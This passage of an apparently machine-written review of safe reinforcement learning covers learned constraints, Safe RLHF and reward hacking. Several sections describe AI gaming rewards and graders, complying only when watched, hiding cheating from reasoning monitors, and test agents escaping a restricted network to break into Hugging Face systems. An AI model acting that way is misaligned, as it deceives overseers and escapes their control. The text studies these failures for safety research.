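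In the simplest test, an agent earned 3 points for each golden tile it moved onto and was supposed to travel clockwise around a track. Without a constraint, it stepped back and forth on one tile, but with a constraint inferred from a single 200-step expert run, it went around the track. The other tests used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earned reward for moving in either direction. Moving backwards was easier, but they were forbidden to go more than 3 units that way. The program used 10 expert runs for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant. The trained agents matched the expert on all three tasks, as did agents trained with a variant of an established imitation method.

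The two methods gave different results when the researchers transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, a simple point-like robot that had to move in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. Agents that used the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method reached expert level. Agents that used the constraints from the imitation method or a plain classifier broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the rules. Those constraints apparently forbade so much that the robots could no longer do their tasks.

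The transfer is encouraging, but the hidden rule was a single boundary in space. For the circling robot, the researchers had also retrained the network on position alone, so the program didn't have to discover that position was what mattered. A warehouse robot given only its own position could learn to stay out of the aisle but not to stay away from people. The method also assumes that actions have predictable results, and it learns absolute prohibitions rather than limits on a running total or rules that depend on what happened earlier.

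Another limit, which more data of the same kind would not remove, is that avoidance is informative only when it puts the demonstrator at some disadvantage. If the stairwell lies off every useful route, a worker who never goes near it provides almost no evidence that it is forbidden.

### Learning from comparisons

People who cannot demonstrate a task can often say which of two attempts is better. The usual way to turn such judgements into a reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers run A to run B:

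P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the reward model scores A at 3 and B at 2, the probability that a rater prefers A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, and the agent then learns to maximise the scores. Only the difference between two scores affects this probability. Scores of 103 and 102 also give 73%, so comparisons alone never establish a score below which a run is unacceptable.

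Rare harms are a serious problem for this method. A set of 1,000 shortcut trips may well contain no collision. Raters then compare these trips with slower, equally uneventful ones on the long route, and they reasonably prefer the quick ones.

Even when the comparisons include a collision, the reward model learns too little about its severity. Suppose the model scores an uneventful shortcut trip 4 points above a long one and subtracts w for a collision. The rater prefers the slow trip to the one with the collision, and the formula gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4 − w)), which is 99.8% at w = 10. Increasing w to the break-even penalty of 4,000 would add only 0.2 percentage points, so training does little to increase it further. The resulting reward model ranks a trip with a collision below any uneventful trip, as the raters wanted, but still favors the shortcut, because a penalty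 of 10 on one trip in 1,000 lowers the average score by only 0.01 points. To learn the right penalty, the designer would have to ask raters to compare batches of trips, such as 1,000 quick trips with one injury against 1,000 slow trips with none.

Raters can also judge only what they see, and clips from the robot's front camera would not show it reversing into someone.

### High accuracy on test pairs and poor behaviour

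Designers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts the preferred option in pairs it has not seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a good result on this test can mean little. They studied causal confusion, which occurs when a learned function relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. In their three simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm.

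In the main experiment, a computer generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they contained no human error. The researchers produced 324 runs by adding different amounts of random action to a skilled policy, and formed all 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a reward model on the pairs, trained a policy on the reward model, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

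| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward earned by each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one in every task, so poor policy training can't be the explanation.

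In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling behind it, so the policy moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with success, and the policy learned to fold its arm and spin. The test pairs came from the same kinds of run as the training pairs, so they did not include the behaviour that the policy reached by optimising the reward.

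A warehouse reward model could fail in the same way. If everyone in the training clips wears a yellow vest, the model may learn to penalise closeness to yellow, and the robot may treat a visitor in a grey coat as empty space. This kind of mistake can happen even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin was always to the right and agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

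In a separate feeding test, Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward model. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information caused the failure through its effect on the reward model. Errors in the simulated preferences also reduced performance. Some reward models trained on imperfect choices were at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on perfect choices, but produced far worse policies.

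Larger reward models did not reliably help. A penalty for straying from the training data made the results worse, because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too. Performance stayed poor even after 50 rounds of collecting fresh comparisons from the latest policy. Removing irrelevant inputs helped in the reaching task, and adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch helped greatly in the scratching task. Both changes require a designer who already knows which inputs matter.

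This failure does not always occur. For HalfCheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right once the researchers supplied enough comparisons. But safety rules seldom reduce to one easily measured quantity, so this result is limited evidence that they can be learned the same way.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

AI companies fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and a reward model learns from their choices. Raters express one overall preference that covers both how useful an answer is and how much harm it could do. Suppose the reward model in effect adds the two. A detailed answer to a dangerous question might get 5 for usefulness and −3 for harm, while a refusal gets 0 for both. The dangerous answer then scores 2 points higher than the refusal,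 and the total doesn't show that usefulness outweighed harm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that models trained this way may put too much weight on helpfulness at the expense of safety.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They believe their work was the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a rater can rank a thorough answer higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, without deciding which matters more. Agreement between raters was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety,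 but only 62% when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings determine only the differences between costs, so the team set a zero point by imagining an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and giving it a cost of 0. They then treated each safety label as an extra comparison with that answer, so unsafe answers should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. The language model learned to maximise the reward while a Lagrange multiplier kept the average cost within a limit.

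They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and from the second round on they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The adjustable multiplier did better than all seven fixed weights, ranging from 0.01 to 100, that they tried for combining the two scores.

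*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier data set of this kind, reports that a learned helpfulness score had no significant correlation with the safety label. Training on helpfulness alone would therefore teach a model very little about safety, which justifies separating the two.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they used a weaker constraint that limits the average cost. In the warehouse, a collision-free trip has a cost of 0 and cannot make up for a collision, but here safe answers have negative costs. Nine answers at −1 and one at +9 average 0, so a model can offset a very harmful answer with especially harmless ones. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable margin in the limit, which makes harmful answers rarer but still allows them to be offset.

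### What later work adds and disputes

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test between training and release. The algorithm sets some prompts aside, measures the costs of the trained model's answers to them, and computes an upper bound on the true average:

average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √(number of answers)

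The value of t depends on the required confidence and is about 1.65 for 95%. Suppose the limit is 0, the test answers have an average cost of −0.2, and the standard deviation is 3. With 400 answers, the bound is about +0.05, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 1,000 answers, the bound is −0.04, and the model passes. To make a pass more likely, the algorithm trains against a pessimistic version of the limit.

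The guarantee covers the average learned cost, so its value depends on how accurate the cost model is. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that gave Dai and colleagues a zero point. A designer who follows them has to set the threshold between safe and unsafe some other way.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the cost model in *Safe RLHF* is itself faulty, first because it reacts to words rather than meaning. A positive cost marks a reply as unsafe, and the model gave 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. It gave 0.70 to a reply that refused to help someone obtain government data and called the idea dangerous and unethical. These are selected examples, but they show how a cost model could teach a language model to avoid certain words rather than harm.

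Their second objection is that a rater comparing two harmless answers must still mark one as more harmful, which raises that answer's cost. Five answers to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. This argument depends on counting each label once. In the training objective that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both its answers, so the number of labels grows as fast as the number of comparisons. A cost model that fitted this objective perfectly would give every answer labelled safe a cost below zero. The locksmith example is better evidence of a fault than the counting argument.

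Pandit and colleagues replace the rankings with a classifier that judges each answer separately, and report that it agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred their final model in roughly 60% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost signal and found it much less effective than their ranked cost model. Pandit and colleagues used different data and a different training method, so the two results do not show whether labels or rankings work better. One drawback of the new labels is that they classify any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

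The change to the training method is a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. In the warehouse, if the robot takes the shortcut on a fraction p of trips, it gains 4p and causes 10p collisions per 10,000 trips, against a budget of 1. With a penalty of λ for each collision above the budget, its score is

4p − λ × max(0, 10p − 1)

For any λ above 0.4, this is highest at exactly p = 10%, the policy that no per-collision penalty could single out. However, the penalty applies to an average over many trips, so the algorithm has to estimate that average during training. Pandit and colleagues criticise Lagrangian methods for being safe only on average, but acknowledge that their own objective also limits an average.

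Other successors change what the constraint applies to. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. It also proposes a method that leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost only when the system produces an answer.

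### Choosing the best answer that passes a safety filter

A system can use learned scores without further training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers, a safety model rejects those it scores as unsafe, and the system returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as selecting an answer that passes the learned safety test but violates the true safety requirement. It is not safety hacking if every answer fails the test and the system returns nothing.

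Any imperfect filter accepts some unsafe answers. Picking an accepted answer at random returns unsafe ones in proportion to their share. Picking the highest-scoring one can do far worse, because the result depends on which group produces the most extreme scores. Suppose each answer independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe but still passing the filter and scoring higher than any safe answer can. If the system generates N answers, it returns an unsafe one whenever at least one such answer appears. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for N = 100 and over 99% for N = 500.

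The main theorem covers cases where safe answers have no fixed maximum score. It applies if there is some score threshold, which may rise with N, above which the expected number of accepted safe answers falls to zero while the expected number of accepted unsafe answers grows without limit. The probability of safety hacking then approaches 100%. This can happen even when both models have tiny average errors. Wachi and colleagues construct an example in which a fraction ε of answers are unsafe but accepted, and about 3/ε answers are enough for a 95% chance of selecting one. An error affecting one answer in 1,000 therefore leads to a 95% chance of failure after about 3,000 answers. The same arithmetic set the number of collision-free trips a tester needs, but here each additional sample makes the deployed system more dangerous.

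In a small simulation, 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The learned reward was much noisier for the unsafe group. Safety hacking rose from 2.3% of selections at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, but stayed near its starting rate when accepted answers were chosen at random.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and ranked them with the helpfulness reward model from *Safe RLHF*. A separate classifier stood in for the true safety requirement. The rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When they replaced only the reward model, with a newer one called Skywork, the rate fell to 6.8%. Prompts where every accepted answer was unsafe accounted for 1.6 percentage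 points with either reward model, so the difference came from how often an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones, which evaluating the filter alone would not reveal.

The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, chooses among the accepted answers at random but gives higher-scoring ones more weight. It caps the learned rewards and limits how far the final choice can depart from plain random selection. If a share κ of accepted answers is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

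κ + √( (R/β) × κ × (1 − κ) )

R is the range of the capped rewards, and β is a setting that pulls the choice towards random selection. With κ = 2.5% and R = β, the limit is about 18%, and it does not grow with N. A larger β lowers the limit but makes the choice depend less on the reward model.

The method cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted, and it can be less safe than ordinary best-of-N. With Skywork and N = 256, it selected unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N, because Skywork's top-ranked answers were safer than its average ones. The theory also assumes that the system draws its answers independently. Wachi and colleagues suspect that agents that revise their work in response to the scores could amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but did not test this.

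### Deriving rules from one-bit warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses much simpler feedback than rankings, which require raters to weigh answers against each other. The feedback is only a warning that a particular step was dangerous, with no reason and no indication of how bad it was. A language model plans and carries out a few runs, reviews them along with their rewards and any warnings, and writes a short list of rules in English for the next round. The model's weights never change, so everything it learns is in the list.

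Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five of the AI Safety Gridworlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety score, and on five office-style tasks with the same structure. Each grid experiment had three rounds of three runs. In one puzzle, pushing a box downwards traps it permanently in a corner. After the first round, Claude had written that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. In an office task, the agent could earn 3 points for closing a support ticket or 1 for resolving it, although closing it without a solution did harm. Both models closed all ten tickets when their instructions were fixed, but learned to resolve them when they received warnings. By the end of all five office tasks, neither model was receiving warnings.

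The grid results varied more. In the puzzle with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, Gemini reached the best hidden score of 41 every time, but Claude's median was 25 and its worst result was 17, the same as with fixed instructions. In a boat race where going the wrong way round does harm, one of Gemini's three experiments ended with 26 warnings in the final round.

Gallego also ran a version without the warnings. In the boat race, Claude's reflections led it to abandon a safe policy, and its median hidden score ended at −10 instead of 20. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The comparison somewhat overstates this effect, because the prompts in that version reported "No safety warnings" after every run, including dangerous ones, so the model lacked the warnings and also received false reassurance.

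A supervisor can check and correct readable rules before the agent acts, which is an advantage over a cost model. But such rules can produce the right behaviour for an incomplete reason. In a puzzle where a button disables the agent's off switch, Claude wrote that the button's cell was "a dangerous hazard". That rule keeps the agent off the button, but it would not stop the agent from disabling its off switch in some other way.

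When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, hidden scores fell by only 15% on average, because the model could look for warnings that recurred across runs. The size of the drop varied widely, though. In the absent-supervisor puzzle, the score fell from 41 to 17 when a fifth of safe steps triggered false warnings.

The method needs something that already recognises danger, and in these tests the warnings came directly from the hidden safety score. The method also learns only from dangers that occur. Nine runs were enough in puzzles where the tempting path was always harmful, but nine trips through the warehouse shortcut would almost certainly produce no collision and so no rule. Gallego expects missed warnings to do more harm than false ones but did not test them.

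## How agents exploit the gap between the reward and the rule

In general, missed warnings are likely to do more harm than false ones, because a harmful act that nobody registers does not lower the score. Training can then favour that act, which results in reward hacking.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take some set of policies that the agent might follow. A proxy reward is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

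J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose the long route through the warehouse takes 60 seconds and the shortcut takes 20, and the owner considers a collision as bad as losing 10,000 points. The table shows the scores for three policies over one trip, or over one minute for the parked robot. The speed proxy gives 10 points per parcel minus 0.1 per second and ignores collisions. The delivery proxy gives 1 point per parcel and ignores both collisions and time.

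| Policy | Speed proxy | Delivery proxy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Long route | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 1 | −2 |

The speed proxy is hackable because switching from the long route to the shortcut raises the proxy from 4 to 8 while the true return falls from 4 to −2. Switching from parking to either route raises both the proxy and the true return, so a designer who watched only the start of training would see nothing wrong.

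The delivery proxy is unhackable if the robot can choose only among these three policies, but hackable if it can also mix them. Among the three, the proxy correctly ranks parking last and scores the two routes equally, which the definition allows. The robot might still take the shortcut, since the proxy doesn't discourage it. With mixing, a robot that takes the long route on 90% of trips and stays parked on the rest scores 0.9 on the proxy and 3 on the true return. Switching from that policy to the shortcut raises the proxy to 1 and lowers the true return to −2.

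Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable across all policies, including randomised ones, only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or scores them all the same. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones, does not help, because the theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every small change to its action probabilities. But for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, some unhackable proxy exists that neither scores them all the same nor copies the true ranking, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

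Finding that proxy can still be difficult. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot should clean three rooms that matter equally. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom gives an unhackable proxy, but rewarding it for the attic alone does not, because the proxy scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a designer can safely reward each with 1 point. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above a clean kitchen.

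The definition is so strict that it counts a proxy as hackable even when the proxy errs on the side of caution. Suppose the designer adds a collision penalty of 20,000 to the speed proxy, twice the owner's figure. The shortcut now scores −12, so the proxy ranks parking above the shortcut, the reverse of the owner's ranking. That makes the proxy hackable, even though its best policy is the long route, which is also what the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem implies that a designer should not expect a proxy to be safe against every possible change of policy. It does not establish whether training will find a harmful change, and the evidence on that comes from experiments.

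### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known example is from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

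DeepMind (2020) classifies the points the boat earned for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The reward for the bicycle agent that rode in loops in 1998 had the same fault. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, the boat would have earned no net shaping reward for circling back to its starting point.

OpenAI suggested that demonstrations would have helped, since nearly all human players try to finish the race, and that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. It also suggested learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes are higher.

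### Dirt hidden from a sensor

The gap in CoastRunners surprised its designers, but Osei (October 2026) built a similar one on purpose in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, and then tried to close it. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four and a bin in another. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, excluding the bin's cell, so it reads 20 at the start and 24 at most. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

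Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the true reward, while the policy that used the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Because the proxy rewarded both almost equally, the agent had almost no reason to use the bin, which takes more steps.

A DQN agent that learned from the sensor ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2.0 for each unit of dirt it covered and each unit it was still carrying at the end.

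| Result of the final policy | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward (at most 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Units of dirt covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered to the bin (true reward, at most 4) | 0 | 2 |

Covering a unit of dirt raises the sensor reading by 1, so the penalty of 2.0 is twice the break-even value. The penalised agent stopped covering dirt but recovered only half of the true reward. It left one unit on the floor and was still carrying another when its 40 steps ran out. Discounting may have contributed, because the penalty for undelivered dirt is applied at the last step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, that penalty counts for less than the 1 point gained by picking up the dirt if the pickup happened 14 or more steps earlier.

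The penalty works as well as it does because it covers every way of fooling this particular sensor. By the end of a run, each unit of dirt that the sensor no longer sees is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot, so

rise in sensor reading = units delivered + units covered + units still carried

The penalty counts exactly the last two terms. Therefore, if a designer stopped the robot from hiding or keeping more than K units, the true reward in every run would be at least the rise in the reading minus K. Osei did not test such a hard limit. The paper also mistakenly lists a rise of 2 for the unpenalised agent, whose reading rose by 3, from 20 to 23.

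Osei could write this penalty only because the exploits were already known. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the sensor reading would rise, the penalty would be zero and the equation would no longer hold. The comparison between the two agents is also confounded, because the penalised one trained for 800 runs instead of 500 and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. This suggests that the penalty removed the incentive to cheat, while the demonstrations taught the agent to clean properly. All training used a single layout.

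### Penalties when some violations go unnoticed

In the cleaning grid, the penalty applied even to hidden dirt that the sensor missed. In practice, the system that applies the penalty also misses some violations. The designer can correct for this by dividing the break-even penalty by the share of violations the system detects, as with the bumper that registered one collision in ten. If the system detects a quarter of the shortcut's collisions, the break-even penalty rises from 4,000 to 4,000 / 0.25 = 16,000.

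This correction works only if the robot cannot predict which violations will go unnoticed. Suppose entering the aisle without permission gains the robot 4 points and carries a penalty of 20 if detected. If the supervisor checks a random quarter of trips, the average penalty for a forbidden entry is 5, so the robot does better by staying out. Now suppose the supervisor relies on a camera that runs only during the day, when a quarter of the trips take place, and the robot's state includes the time. The robot stays out by day and enters at night. On trips without permission, it averages 3 points more than a robot that always obeys, and the camera records no violations. Increasing the penalty would not change this behavior, because the robot never incurs it.

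Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, work out when heavy penalties can make up for rare checks. Penalties for people are limited, for example by how much money an offender has, but a company that writes an agent's training objective can set the penalty as high as it likes. Gans and Holden find that rare random checks can then deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance when a check will happen. If an agent can erase the evidence and lose less by doing so than it gains from the violation, no penalty or frequency of checking will deter every type.

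Learning the schedule is also a problem that larger penalties cannot solve. Suppose the warehouse robot can find out, at a cost of 1 point, whether the supervisor will check a given trip. If the supervisor checks a share a of trips, a robot that finds out each time and enters only when unchecked gains an average of

4 × (1 − a) − 1

This does not depend on the size of the penalty, and it is positive whenever the supervisor checks fewer than 75% of trips. Rare checks with severe penalties give an agent the most to gain from learning the schedule, even though they look efficient.

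In the model, stronger auditing deters some agents but leads the others to hide more, so the chance of catching an agent that still violates can fall. If a manager hires more inspectors and they find fewer violations, the manager cannot tell from that number alone whether fewer violations occurred.

### The argument that training favours undetected violations

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2 December 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the training of language-model agents. The agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. On some tasks, breaking a rule earns more on average than keeping it, even after the penalties. Training then favours policies that treat the rule as an obstacle to get around. The kind of agent that *Inverse Reward Design* proposed would instead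 treat the rule as evidence of what its designers wanted.

The same incentive can distort the agent's reasoning, even if nobody scores it. When a language model writes out its reasoning before it acts, an update that makes a rewarded action more likely also makes the reasoning that led to it more likely. If the model concludes that a rule does not apply in this case, breaks the rule and gets more reward, training makes both the conclusion and the action more likely. Baum calls this motivated reasoning.

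Separate alignment training, in which the model earns reward for respecting safety rules, may not be enough to prevent this. If the model can distinguish that training from its ordinary tasks, it can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. Further training may also make the agent better at avoiding the monitor, and so less safe, even if the reward and the rule stay the same. In the warehouse, a penalty of 20 keeps the robot out of the aisle when the supervisor notices a quarter of its forbidden entries. If practice lowers that share to a tenth, the average penalty per entry drops from 5 to 2, and the robot makes a net gain of 2 points by entering.

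*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, November 2026) makes a related argument using the example of an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the private content of the messages it handles. The paper compares an agent that always follows this rule with one that follows it only when a violation would be noticed.

| Kind of run | Always complies | Complies only where it would be caught | Effect on training |
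|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, and a violation would be noticed | Discloses nothing | Discloses nothing | None |
| Scored, but a violation would be missed | Discloses nothing, and the deal stalls | Discloses, and closes the deal | Favours the second agent |
| Not scored | Discloses nothing | Discloses when it pays | None |

None of the rows shows training favouring the agent that always complies. The push in the middle row gets stronger as the agent earns more reward for closing deals.

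Baum and colleagues add an objection that would hold even if a monitor detected every violation. They argue that an agent can learn a rule from a reward only as a penalty, which a large enough gain can always outweigh. A person who keeps a confidence does not normally treat the value of a deal as a reason to disclose it.

### What the argument assumes about training

The case in the middle row of the table arises only in tasks where an unnoticed violation succeeds and no compliant run does as well. Training designers have some control over whether these conditions hold. In Shen's office tasks, software caught every violation and a compliant solution always existed, and the penalised model completed more tasks safely than it had before training. That result is compatible with the argument, but it shows that the trouble comes from strong task rewards combined with missed violations, rather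 than from task rewards alone.

An incentive to break a rule doesn't guarantee that a given model will learn to break it. The agent also has to happen to commit the violation during training, because training cannot reward behaviour that never occurs. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how models learn to cheat. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise cheating from one problem to another, whereas models in the GPT-OSS family did so much more readily after training on examples. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) readily found cheating in another setting, where models that should have worked out a general logical rule instead listed the answers case by case, because the automatic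 checker tested only whether the answers were correct.

Another assumption is that the agent can tell when a violation would go unnoticed. If checks are truly random, it cannot, so as with the shortcut, a high enough penalty makes compliance the better choice everywhere. Baum and colleagues reply that deployed agents can often tell whether anyone is observing them and may be able to change whether they are observed.

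The first and last rows are ties, so which agent training produces depends on how the model behaved beforehand and how it generalises. The reward in those rows does not train a model that already keeps confidences to stop. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that such influences may affect the outcome, and they do not claim that every trained model complies only when watched. Their argument about penalties is also limited to training by reward. They note that it does not cover training on written explanations of the rules, which attaches no penalty to violations, although such training doesn't specify what the model does unobserved either.

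The general claim that a large enough gain can always outweigh a penalty is the weakest part of the argument, because it conflicts with the earlier results on penalties large enough to work like a ban. It holds only if deployed agents encounter gains larger than their training penalties were set to outweigh. That may well happen to an agent with access to money or computers, but it would have to be shown for each deployment.

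### What better detection changes

A better monitor lowers the break-even penalty and moves runs from the middle row of the table to the first, where cheating no longer increases expected reward. With perfect detection during training, the two agents would earn the same reward in every row, so training would no longer favour the agent that complies only when watched, but it would not favour the other agent either.

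The benefit of monitoring can also fade if the monitor's verdicts feed back into the reward, because the agent then learns to evade the monitor. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised an agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. If the monitor is itself a learned safety score, the agent can also learn to exploit the score's errors. Baum concludes that better monitoring helps but leads to a cat-and-mouse game in which even one loss for developers might be unacceptable.

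Gans and Holden are more hopeful, because their conditions depend partly on the designer's choices. If the robot keeps the only record of its own movements, a larger penalty may teach it to falsify the record. If a sensor on the aisle door records every entry and the robot cannot alter the log, a large penalty works. A lock on the door, which removes the forbidden action from the robot's options, works better still. Baum and colleagues recommend this kind of solution for rules that no gain should outweigh, though it requires someone to specify the forbidden actions in advance. For other rules, they suggest giving the agent credit for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

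### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents got out of the restricted test network and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their task was to exploit designated weaknesses in test systems and submit the answers they found there. Many of the agents already had the answers, according to Gans and Holden, although press accounts such as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describe the break-in as a search for them. Gans and Holden cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, which found that the agents were largely trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected OpenAI's scorer to check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, but it did not.

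Gans and Holden trace the behaviour to the incentives in the evaluation. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Only a correct answer earned credit, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away only that credit. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and an unauthorised attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding undetected. The attempt is then worth 0.1 points on average, while stopping is worth 0. Even with a 99% chance of detection, stopping would not be the better choice. If stopping and reporting failure earned 0.2 points, it would be better than an attempt with a 10% chance of success.

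The agents tried to alter the evidence of the main violation, but it survived, so concealment did not defeat oversight. Gans and Holden blame the small penalty and a scoring procedure that was fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it. OpenAI could change both. However, this explanation assumes that the agents acted on what they believed the scorer would reward. An evaluation does not train the model, so any tendency to act this way must have come from earlier training.

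### Models that follow what the grader rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for that tendency directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model. This differs from reward hacking, which can be a learned habit, such as skipping difficult software tests, that involves no reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave well because it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

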